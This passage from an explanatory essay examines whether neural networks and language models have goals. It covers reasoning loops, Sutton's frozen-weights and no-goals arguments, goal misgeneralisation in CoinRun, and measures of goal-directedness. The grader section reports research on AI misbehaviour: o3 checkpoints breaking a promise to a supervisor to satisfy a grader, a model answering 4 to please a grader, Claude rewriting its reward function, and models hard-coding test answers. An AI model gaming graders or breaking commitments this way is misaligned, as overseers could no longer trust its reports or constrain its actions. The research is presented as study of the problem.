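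This proof uses a simplified form of attention that averages the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest. Brösamle and Eckstein's version is closer to real models because it uses ordinary attention and heavily rounded numbers. Their transformer simulates t steps of a Turing machine by generating a number of tokens proportional to t, but its depth and width must grow with log t. They calculate that a common 16-bit number format would be precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

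Like the universal approximation theorem, these results don't show that training will find a suitable θ. Kurtulush measured how much writing out reasoning helps trained models. Three open models from 2024 answered the same questions twice, once with room only for a short answer and once with up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning. On school maths problems, the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B, rose from 39.9 to 93.8 per cent. Across two sets of maths problems, the three models gained between 54 and 68 percentage points. As the number of dependent steps in a problem rose, accuracy fell when the models gave only short answers but stayed roughly level when they wrote out their reasoning.

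On two tests made up largely of factual questions, writing out their reasoning raised the models' scores by at most 4.6 points. That fits the theory, although the models may have scored well without writing because they had seen some of the questions in training. The programming results fit the theory less well, since writing raised the largest model's score by 23.2 points but lowered a smaller model's by 28.7. The models could also use at least 32 tokens for their short answers, so they weren't restricted to a single pass. Newer models may depend less on writing, since Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

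### Loops without words

A loop can feed activations back into the network instead of words. Recurrent networks read one token at a time and combine each with a list of numbers carried over from the previous step. Such a network can follow the cups by keeping their current arrangement in that list. A looped transformer sends the activations at every position back to its first layer and runs the same layers again. Another design, Coconut, uses the final activations as the next input instead of a token.

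*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares these designs with written reasoning. It treats a computation as a diagram in which each intermediate result depends on earlier ones. Written reasoning produces the results one at a time, so the number of tokens grows with the number of results. A loop can compute every result on the same level of the diagram at once, so the number of rounds grows only with the number of levels. Combining 1,024 cup instructions in pairs takes 1,023 combinations, arranged in ten levels, so written reasoning needs roughly a thousand steps, while a loop needs a number of rounds proportional to the ten levels.

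More generally, let TCᵏ be the class of problems that TC⁰ circuits can solve if their depth may grow as (log n)ᵏ. Xu and Sato proved that (log n)ᵏ rounds of a loop can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while the same number of written steps can't solve any problem outside TCᵏ⁻¹. The loop needs a wider network to hold many results at once, and it recomputes every position in each round. Xu and Sato argue that a round still takes about as long as writing a token, because writing tokens one by one leaves much of the hardware idle.

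Xu and Sato also found an advantage for written reasoning. A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it computes, so it can produce many random solutions to a problem and use them to estimate how many there are, such as the number of ways to colour a map so that no neighbouring countries match. They proved that written reasoning can make reliable estimates of this kind in cases where the loops can't compute the exact count. But the loops in this comparison were deterministic, so the advantage may come from the random choices and have little to do with words.

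### Activations, text and parameters

A running language model has three kinds of memory. Its activations last for one pass, although systems often store some of them to save the time of recomputing them from the text. The text in the context lasts as long as the surrounding program keeps it in the input, which has a maximum length, such as 256,000 tokens. The parameters stay the same from one conversation to the next. In the corridor robot, the value of h₁ is an activation, a note reading "parcel on board" would be text in the context, and the −8.5 in the formula is a parameter.

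A model can compute for longer within a limited context if it summarises its work. In a method that Brösamle and Eckstein analysed, the model ends each stretch of writing with a summary and continues from that summary alone. Earlier steps can then be dropped, so the context only has to be as long as the working space the computation needs. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by imitating a standard search, which tries a number and goes back if it leads to a contradiction. Models that used summaries reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size without summaries failed once the text grew too long. Larger models handled long texts better, but doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference.

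### The frozen-weights objection

Besides arguing that language models lack goals, Richard Sutton objects that they stop learning. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, the interviewer suggested that chatbots already learn by remembering things about their users and picking up others from the context. Sutton replied, "Their weights never change."

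Sutton and Javed base this objection on their big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. An agent's knowledge can therefore only be a rough approximation, which the agent should keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Javed objects to stopping training at release, not to training a model beforehand. His example is people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk. Over two or three years, they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

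Some models' weights do change after deployment. The code editor Cursor collects data from many users of its autocomplete model and uses it to update the weights in one large batch. Javed accepts this as continual learning, but a single user can't use it to teach their own copy something specific.

Training on each new experience as it arrives would solve that problem, but it leads to catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new destroys earlier knowledge. The corridor robot moves right when this number is positive:

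max(0, p + b) − 10 max(0, p − 4) − 8.5

Suppose the robot's wheels slip, so that it sets off for the parcel from cell 3 with six units of battery and runs out on the way home. A training step on this case might change the constant from −8.5 to −9.5. The result for cell 3 with six units then falls from 0.5 to −0.5, and the robot turns back there, as intended. But p + b also equals 9 when the robot is at the charger with a full battery, so it now turns left there too, into the wall, and never sets out for the parcel again.

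Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and proposes two changes to training. One is to give every parameter its own step size, which determines how far one example can move it, and to learn the step sizes along with the parameters. Most would become tiny, so a new example would change only a few parameters. The robot's constant, which every decision uses, would hardly move.

The other change is an algorithm called continual backpropagation. Backpropagation is the method that trained the digit network. It starts from random parameters, and Sutton says that long training uses up this initial variety. The new algorithm, which he and his colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, keeps adding more:

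1. It adjusts the parameters by ordinary backpropagation.
2. It keeps a running score for each intermediate unit, based on how active the unit is and how large its outgoing weights are.
3. It replaces a very small share of the lowest-scoring units with new ones. Their incoming weights are random, and their outgoing weights start at zero so that the new units don't disturb the output.
4. It protects the new units from replacement for a while, which gives backpropagation time to strengthen the useful ones.

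Sutton describes this as generating new features at random and using backpropagation to test them. This method mainly keeps the network able to learn, while the separate step sizes protect what it has already learned. The combination is still a plan, which Sutton hopes to make work over the next couple of years. Javed adds that developers would have to train a new language model from scratch rather than apply the combination to an existing one, because the step sizes have to develop together with everything else.

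### Learning with fixed weights

A system can learn without changing its weights, if learning means that its behaviour improves with experience. The transformers in the previous section that tracked belief states updated them with every symbol while θ stayed fixed. Training a small neural network on a list of examples takes a polynomial number of steps, so by the theorem about P, some transformer with fixed parameters could carry out that training by writing down the intermediate numbers. The small network's weights would change from step to step, but they would be text in the transformer's context. If the system also saves notes in files and reads them back later, what it learns can outlast a single context.

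Javed answers that new context only changes the model's state, and that the model responds to it in ways it has already learned. This is true, but backpropagation also follows a fixed rule, however much it changes the network it trains. So the frozen weights can't be a problem just because they are a fixed rule for using experience. The objection has to be that language models learned a poor rule in training, or that text is a poor place to store what they learn afterwards.

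The second of these complaints seems stronger. Sutton points out that training a language model creates a huge number of new concepts in its weights, and he wants that process to continue. A note can record that someone has moved the charger, but it is harder to see how notes could replace the years of small corrections through which a person relearns to walk. Storing the raw experience instead would soon overflow the context. But changing the weights doesn't guarantee good learning. When Vafa and colleagues trained their Othello network further on a new task, it made no better use of the board than a network that had never seen the game.

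### Whether a loop is extra architecture

A loop is, strictly speaking, extra architecture, because some program has to return the network's output to its input. But the basic program takes only a few lines of code, is the same for every task, and contains no information about cups, Sudoku or parcels. Running the network a thousand times this way is also a function from one text to another, and its only learned parameters are the same θ. The loop provides more steps and somewhere to keep results, and θ determines what the system does with them, so the same loop would produce gibberish with an untrained network. For the question of whether goals, planning and the rest need their own machinery, it is therefore more accurate to treat a simple loop as another use of the same mapping.

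The same goes for summaries and notes, as long as the network's output determines what the system saves and when it reads it back. If a programmer writes rules for what to remember or which of several answers to choose, those rules determine part of the system's behaviour, so they are extra architecture in a more substantial sense. Continual training also goes beyond a loop, because it changes the mapping while the system is in use. If Sutton and Javed are right that an intelligent system needs continual training, then no fixed θ is enough, however many times the network runs.

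## How a network comes to have a goal

The corridor robot goes to cell 5 because someone chose nine numbers that send it there. Its owner could also have supplied the goal through the robot's input, or written it as an objective for a planning program to use. All three arrangements can produce the same behaviour until the goal changes. Suppose there are parcels in cells 3 and 5, and the owner has always wanted the one in cell 5 but now wants the one in cell 3.

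### A goal in the input

A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a|s, g), takes a goal g as well as the situation s and gives the probability of each action a. For the robot, s is its cell p and battery level b, and g can be the cell of the wanted parcel. The fixed numbers in its network then become expressions that depend on g:

h₁ = max(0, p + b)

h₂ = max(0, p − g + 1)

f_θ(p, b, g) = h₁ − 10h₂ − 2g + 1.5

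With g = 5, this is the old network. With g = 3, a fully charged robot at the charger gets 9 − 0 − 6 + 1.5 = 4.5 and sets off to the right. When it reaches cell 3 with six units left, it gets 9 − 10 − 6 + 1.5 = −5.5 and turns back. The owner only has to enter a 3, and no parameter changes. Once the robot has the parcel, setting g to 1 sends it left from every cell and brings it home.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) treats a goal more generally as a yes-or-no test on situations, such as "in cell 3" or "in cell 3 with at least four units of battery". Training a policy for many goals is slow when only success is rewarded, because an untrained robot rarely reaches the right cell. The method therefore also learns from failures, by treating a run that aimed for cell 5 but ended in cell 2 as a successful example of reaching cell 2. In *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026), one final situation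 can serve as an example for several tests, and the user decides afterwards which properties matter.

The input can also state how much reward the system should get. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer to predict actions from past situations, past actions and the total reward still to come. To use it, someone enters the total they want, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. For example, suppose each move in the corridor costs one point until the robot reaches cell 5. A robot that wanders at random from cell 3 sometimes goes right twice, for a total of −2. If it goes left first, it needs at least four moves, so every recorded walk from cell 3 with a total of −2 starts with a move to the right. A network that has only learned to predict actions will therefore output "right" when someone asks for −2. Chen and colleagues found shortest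 paths through a small graph this way, although the training data contained only random walks.

The requested total specifies how much reward to get but not what earns it. In the corridor, no number would specify that this network should fetch the parcel from cell 3. The number may also have no effect on the network's actions. Yang and Zhang (2026) report in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* that in a simulated running task, the requested total hardly affected what existing models of this kind did. They corrected this by adding a penalty during training whenever a request for more reward led to an action that a critic rated lower.

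A prompt also supplies a goal as input, and words can express far more than a cell number can. But a prompt has the intended effect only if training has made the network respond to it. A model that has only learned to predict text may continue a request for a poem with further requests, because lists of requests are common in human writing. Developers have to train it to carry out the request.

### A goal compiled into the parameters

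Reinforcement learning can build a goal into θ. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) derives one of the simplest methods, called REINFORCE. If we ignore discounts on later rewards, its update after each action is

θ ← θ + αG ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s)

Here a is the action the system took in situation s, G is the total reward it received from then on, and α sets the size of the step. The last part is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters most increases the logarithm of the action's probability. The calculation leaves out rewards from before the action because their average contribution is zero.

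For example, suppose the robot chooses at random, and in cell 3 with six units of battery it goes right with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The parameter z starts at 0, which makes the probability 0.5. The robot goes right, brings the parcel home and receives a reward of 1. With α = 1, the update adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to z, and the probability rises to 0.62. A second success raises it to 0.71.

A run that receives no reward leaves z unchanged, so developers often replace G with the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected. An action that turns out worse than expected then becomes less likely. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a popular method called proximal policy optimisation also removes the incentive to change an action's probability too much in one update.

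The update strengthens whatever in the network made the action likely. The reward only scales the change in the parameters. It isn't an input to the network, and the formula doesn't require the network to represent rewards or parcels. After training, the robot reliably goes to cell 5, even though no one could identify a parameter that represents cell 5.

When the owner's wishes change, this robot still walks past the parcel in cell 3 and fetches the other one. Redirecting it takes a new reward and more training, and some of the old goal may remain. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then retrained copies of them on a different object. They tested 108 agents in mazes that each contained two objects, mostly in combinations the agents hadn't encountered.

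The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, and these scores predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in 90 per cent of held-out pairs. After retraining on a second goal, agents still favoured the colour and shape of the first, even when the second had neither. If the two goals shared one feature, agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. For example, retraining an agent from a red cross to a red diamond may strengthen its attraction to red more than its attraction to diamonds.

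Training with reward can also build a general rule into a network's parameters, such as "go to the cell given in the input". The flexible network with input g has such a rule, and so does a language model that follows instructions. A new input can change their immediate goals, but only further training can change their disposition to adopt whatever goal the input contains.

### A goal in a separate objective

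A planning program can store the goal as a rule that scores outcomes. For the robot, the rule might give ten points if the parcel from cell 5 ends up in cell 1, and subtract a hundred if the battery runs out away from the charger. A full battery allows eight moves, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences. The program uses a world model to predict where each sequence leads, scores the results and carries out the sequence with the highest score. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has proposed a design with a separate cost module for this kind of scoring.

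To get the parcel from cell 3, the owner changes one number in the rule. The world model is still correct, so the program can find a new route without training. If someone moved the charger instead, only the world model would need correcting. A compiled policy doesn't keep the goal and the world model separate, so either change may require retraining.

A written objective can still be wrong. If the rule gives ten points for "a parcel in cell 1", the robot may bring the parcel the owner doesn't want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this goal misspecification, where the stated goal is an imperfect substitute for the intended one. Rewards can be misspecified too. In one experiment the report describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

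### Why a training objective isn't automatically a goal

A network can learn the wrong goal even if the reward is exactly right. Suppose the robot's network receives the parcel's position q as an input, and the robot earns a reward for each parcel it brings home. During training, the only parcel is always in cell 5. To determine where the robot turns back, the network could compute max(0, p − q + 1), which depends on the parcel's position, or max(0, p − 4), which doesn't. Both produce the same moves and the same rewards on every training run, so which one the network learns depends not on the reward but on its starting parameters and on what it learns most easily.

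Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations of this in modern networks. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities but appears to pursue something other than the reward.

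More varied training reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere in the level.

In another test, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic, which had guided the agent's training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, where the coin had usually been. But all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going. The reward was for the coin, but the critic had learned to value the wall and the policy had learned to go right. So even a correct critic might not give the policy the same goal.

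These were small networks in simple games, but *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) found the same kind of mistake in language models. In the biased training questions, the correct answer was always option A. The reward was accurate for every question, but the models learned to pursue the answer's position, which affected their answers on data outside the training set.

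### When the goal is to satisfy the grader

Language models can also learn a goal that the CoinRun agent could not have learned. Their training data includes text about reinforcement learning, so they can form beliefs about the program that grades their work, and training may reward them for acting on those beliefs.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, because a model might recognise claims placed in its prompt as a test. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and was given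 a task that it couldn't finish without that tool.

| Saved version of o3 | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. In coding tests, the models also increasingly sided with the grader during training, while their preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. These versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that the public used. But the companion post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* points to a similar trend in newer models, reporting Anthropic's finding that its Fable 5 model increasingly tracks whether it can exploit its environment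 for reward.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2022 essay that reinforcement learning would not normally produce systems that mainly pursue reward for its own sake. He defended this in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. When language models cheat, he wrote, they mostly find unintended ways to look as if they have done the task, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. When Anthropic tried to nudge its model Claude towards rewriting its own reward function, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner withdrew one of his original arguments, which assumed that a system would not have learned about reward by the early stages of reinforcement learning. Language models have already learned about it from the text they were first trained on, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start.

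The o3 experiment is better evidence of reward-seeking than cheating alone, because changing only the models' beliefs about the grader and its rival changed what they did. It doesn't show that they sought reward for its own sake, since Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it seeks approval for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several closely related motives are at least as plausible. *When is reward ever the optimization target* goes further than Turner and argues that this kind of training can produce a network that plans for reward internally, much as evolution, which doesn't plan, produced people who do.

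### Sutton's argument that language models have no goals

The case that Richard Sutton made against language models having goals, in his September 2025 interview with Patel, has four steps:

1. Intelligence requires a goal.
2. A goal concerns changing the world.
3. Predicting the next token changes nothing.
4. So language models have no substantive goal.

Sutton bases the link between intelligence and goals on a definition by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Without goals, Sutton said, something is just "a behaving system". McCarthy's definition doesn't specify whose goals they must be. The robot that takes g as an input can achieve any of five goals and prefers none of them. If it could do the same for thousands of complicated goals, it would seem odd to call it unintelligent just because somebody else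 chose them. The definition supports the claim that an intelligent system can pursue goals, but not that it must have one of its own.

The link between goals and changing the world is sound if "changing" includes preventing changes. Keeping the battery charged is a goal, even though success means that nothing goes wrong. "The world" must also include things like files and proofs, as Sutton's concession about mathematics implies.

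Sutton said, "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." This is true only of the stage of training that uses existing text, where the next word in the document stays the same whatever the model predicts. When the model is in use, its output becomes part of its next input and affects everything that follows. If a program runs the model's commands, those tokens can delete a file or send an email. Sutton himself had said moments earlier that the next token is what the model should say or do.

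Sutton's conclusion also requires the premise that if predicting text isn't a goal, a network trained to predict text can't have one. CoinRun is evidence against inferring a network's goals from its training objective, because the agent was rewarded only for coins but learned to go right.

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2026) makes the general point that training by prediction shapes what a network computes without the network having to think about prediction. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either, and a monk can use the same kind of brain to choose celibacy. Alexander's example is Claude, which predicts where a line of text will break by representing the position in the line as a point on a spiral in six dimensions and rotating the spiral to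 compare that position with the line's length. This argument shows that Sutton's inference doesn't follow, but it doesn't show that any language model has a goal.

### Does predicting people require goals?

Another reply is that human writing is full of people who want things, so a good predictor has to represent what they want. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* makes a similar argument about disease. A doctor writing case notes only records what happened, but a model predicting those notes has to predict what will happen to the patient, and beyond a certain accuracy this requires some theory of the disease. Similarly, a model can predict an angry customer's next letter more easily if it has inferred whether the customer wants a refund or an apology.

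Sutton doubts that language models have a model of the world. He says they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Even if he is right, representing people's goals would help a model predict what they say.

But representing a goal is different from having it. Alexander notes that someone who predicts a tiger's behaviour has to know that tigers like to bite people. Knowing this doesn't make anyone want to bite people. Similarly, the Othello network represented the board but had no preference about who won. So the argument from prediction shows that a language model probably contains some of what goal-directed behaviour requires, such as knowledge of what people want and how they go about getting it, but something else has to make the model act on that knowledge.

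Later training by reward can do this. Sutton's strongest complaint is that in ordinary text prediction "there's no right thing to say", because the model gets no feedback on whether its words achieved anything. In reinforcement learning, he said, the right thing to do is whatever earns reward, and the reward can be anything, from winning at chess to a squirrel's nuts. The reward could therefore also be for writing a program that passes its tests, and a language model trained on such rewards has had a right thing to do by Sutton's standard. He could still object that the rewards stop when training ends, but that concerns whether the model keeps learning. The corridor robot shows that a system can pursue a goal for as long as it runs without receiving another reward.

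### Whose goal is it when the model plays a character?

Suppose a prompt introduces Mara, who wants to sell her bicycle for at least £200. A language model writes Mara's messages, and a real buyer replies. When the buyer offers £150, Mara mentions the new tyres and asks for £220. If the prompt says £100 instead of £200, she accepts the £150. Her messages steer the conversation towards a sale from many starting points and change when the desired price changes, so they meet the working definition of goal-directed behaviour.

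It's natural to attribute the goal to Mara, since it appears with her and disappears when the conversation ends. The same network could also write the buyer's messages, and its output would then be aimed at lowering the price. If selling the bicycle at a high price were the network's own goal, that goal shouldn't reverse whenever the speaker changes.

Mara can't do anything by herself. The network alone turns "at least £200" into a counter-offer, and the buyer pays real money. A character in a printed novel is different because nothing a reader does can change the character's plans.

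A sceptic could say that nobody here has a goal and the model only writes what a seller would probably say. Changing how the prompt describes Mara's skill would test this. If it describes her as a hopeless negotiator, a good predictor should write a hopeless message, even if its activations carry enough information for a better one. A system trying to get £200 would use the better message. If Mara is competent, the most probable message is often also the most effective, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

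The robot with the input g suggests that a goal belongs to the network running with a particular input, which would settle most of this. While g = 3, the robot is pursuing the parcel in cell 3. It would be strange to attribute that goal to the number 3, or to θ alone, since the same θ would send the robot to cell 5 if g were 5. Mara's goal likewise belongs to the network running with her prompt, as long as the messages adapt to reach her price. Her goal is no more a property of the parameters alone than the buyer's goal is.

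A goal that θ produced under every prompt would belong to the network rather than to the character it was playing. One of the o3 transcripts seems to show something closer to such a goal. A user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is. An assistant that tries to please graders might also be another character that training has made the default. If so, the behaviour should disappear when a prompt casts the model as someone with no interest in grades.

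## How researchers test whether a network pursues a goal

Researchers can test whether a network has a goal by watching what it does or by examining its activations. Most behavioural tests build on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

### The intentional stance

An observer who takes what Dennett called the physical stance predicts a system's behaviour from the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. An observer who takes the intentional stance instead treats the system as a rational agent and predicts what it would do given its beliefs and desires. The physical stance works better for a thrown stone because, as *Agents and Devices* points out, "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. For a network like AlphaGo's, "it wants to win" is more useful than a physical description.

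Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is just a matter of being successfully predictable in this way. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes his 1981 claim that a system whose behaviour the strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, a researcher can establish that a system has a goal without knowing anything about its internal workings.

Attributing beliefs and desires to language models predicts their behaviour less reliably than it does for people or animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that changing the context easily changes a model's apparent beliefs, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Beliefs and desires that predict a model's behaviour well in one conversation may therefore fail to predict it in the next.

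### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by the outcome it pursues. Since any system can be described either way, they compare how well the two kinds of description predict its actions. If both start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

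M_g is the probability that the agent hypotheses, averaged together, give to the observed actions. M_d is the same for the device hypotheses.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under each agent hypothesis, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. Under the device hypotheses, each move depends on the previous move and the contents of the cell in front. There are about 10¹⁴ such rules, even counting only those without randomness. In the table, a lower number means a better prediction, and each difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

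| Behaviour | Device (−ln M_d) | Agent (−ln M_g) | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

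The result depends on which hypotheses the observer includes. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Hypotheses that treated it as an agent with a single fixed goal predicted this path much worse than device hypotheses did (92.1 against 64.5, where lower is better). When Orseau and colleagues added agents that occasionally change their goal, the agent figure fell to 30.3, so the triangle counted as an agent. They accept this dependence and call the probability subjective.

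### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure of how much a suspected goal helps to predict a system's choices. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. If the system chooses among k actions at each step, then

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π[ Σₜ ( ln π′(aₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/k) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, and U is a utility function, which gives each outcome a score. Π_U is a set of model policies that contains, for each possible average score, the most random policy that achieves it, so the only assumption about the system is how well it scores. The expression in the brackets compares the model's prediction of each action aₜ in situation sₜ with a blind guess. E_π averages this over what the system does, and the maximum selects the model that predicts best.

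For a single decision, the model policies have the form

π′(a | s) = e^(βU(s, a)) / Σ e^(βU(s, a′))

where U(s, a) is the expected score of action a, and the sum covers all the available actions a′. The number β determines how strongly the model prefers high scores. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably.

Suppose the corridor robot is in cell 3 with a full battery, and the parcel is equally likely to be in cell 2 or cell 4. The robot can see where the parcel is and makes one move, which scores 1 if it reaches the parcel and 0 if not. If the robot moves towards the parcel 80 per cent of the time, the best model has β = ln 4, because this gives that move a probability of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The model's average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, while a model that gives each move a probability of 0.5 gets ln 0.5 = −0.69. The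 robot's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A robot that always moves to the parcel has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves.

Longer runs give more evidence. If the robot has eight moves to fetch the parcel from cell 5 and return to the charger in cell 1, only one sequence of moves succeeds. A robot that always completes the trip scores 8 × 0.69 = 5.5, which corresponds to odds of 256 to 1 against random movement.

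Now suppose a robot in cell 3 always goes right, wherever the parcel is. It finds the parcel half the time, no better than chance, so its MEG for reaching the parcel is 0. But if the parcel is always in cell 4, the same habit gets the full 0.69. MEG therefore can't distinguish a goal from a habit if the habit works in the test situations, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG can change when the situations do. The CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there, would have had a high MEG for collecting coins on its training levels.

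The choice of outcomes also affects the measurement. Any policy that never varies its choices perfectly fits a utility function that rewards exactly those choices, so MacDermott and colleagues say it wouldn't be very informative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. MEG is always 0 for outcomes the system can't affect, so the digit reader has no goal-directedness towards what the next image shows.

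MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure only in a small grid world with a cliff. The measured value fell as they made the policy more random. It also fell for perfect policies when they enlarged the target area, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing it.

### How fully language models use their abilities

A model may fail at a task because it isn't able to do it, which reveals little about its goals. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measured how much of its ability a model uses:

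GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average score, R₀ is the score from acting at random, and R* is the score it would get by using its abilities fully. For example, if a random pair of blocks would make a 15 cm tower, the model builds one of 17 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 18 cm, then GD is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or 2/3. To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested the model on each part of the task separately, then simulated how it would score on the full task if it did each part as well as it had in those tests.

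They tested eight models in March and April 2025, in a text-based world with three to five blocks. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent. There were four tasks:

- build the tallest possible tower from two blocks
- divide blocks of known height into two towers, making the lower one as tall as possible
- plan and build two such towers while a fifth of the actions go wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia interrupt the work
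- do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

No model was fully goal-directed on the two tasks that required measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that it was uncertain whether they fell short. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and built the towers without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained far below what it could have achieved.

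When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task, so longer conversations were not the main cause of the shortfall. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the shortfall is a fairly general property of each model.

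The shortfall could still reflect a competing goal rather than weak pursuit of this one. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to give short answers, which conflicts with careful measurement. A high score also does not show what produces the behaviour, because a fixed habit of measuring every block ten times would raise it too. The models are now old, so the method is more useful than their scores.

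Longer runs can also test whether a model keeps its goal. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, had agents pursue an intermediate goal before returning to the one in their instructions. The longer agents spent on the intermediate goal, the more the goals they stated at the end differed from the original.

### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined tests of behaviour with probes of a model's activations. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. The share of its moves that were on a shortest path was 97.3 per cent in 7 × 7 grids and 78.7 per cent in 15 × 15 grids.

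Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence that the model wasn't relying on simple habits such as usually going right. The model also handled an intermediate goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal square every time.

The model also went after keys it didn't need. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another test, the model could take either of two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and it picked up that key in 67.3 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may have contributed, since it stressed that the model had to pick up the key before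 opening a door.

The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. A nonlinear probe labelled about 70 per cent of cells correctly as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. It tended to mark several neighbouring cells as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two steps from the actual goal, even in the largest grids. On 11 × 11 grids the nonlinear probe was 75.7 per cent accurate and a linear one only 39.1 per cent. As with the first Othello probes, the nonlinear probe may have computed some of the layout itself instead of just reading it from the activations.

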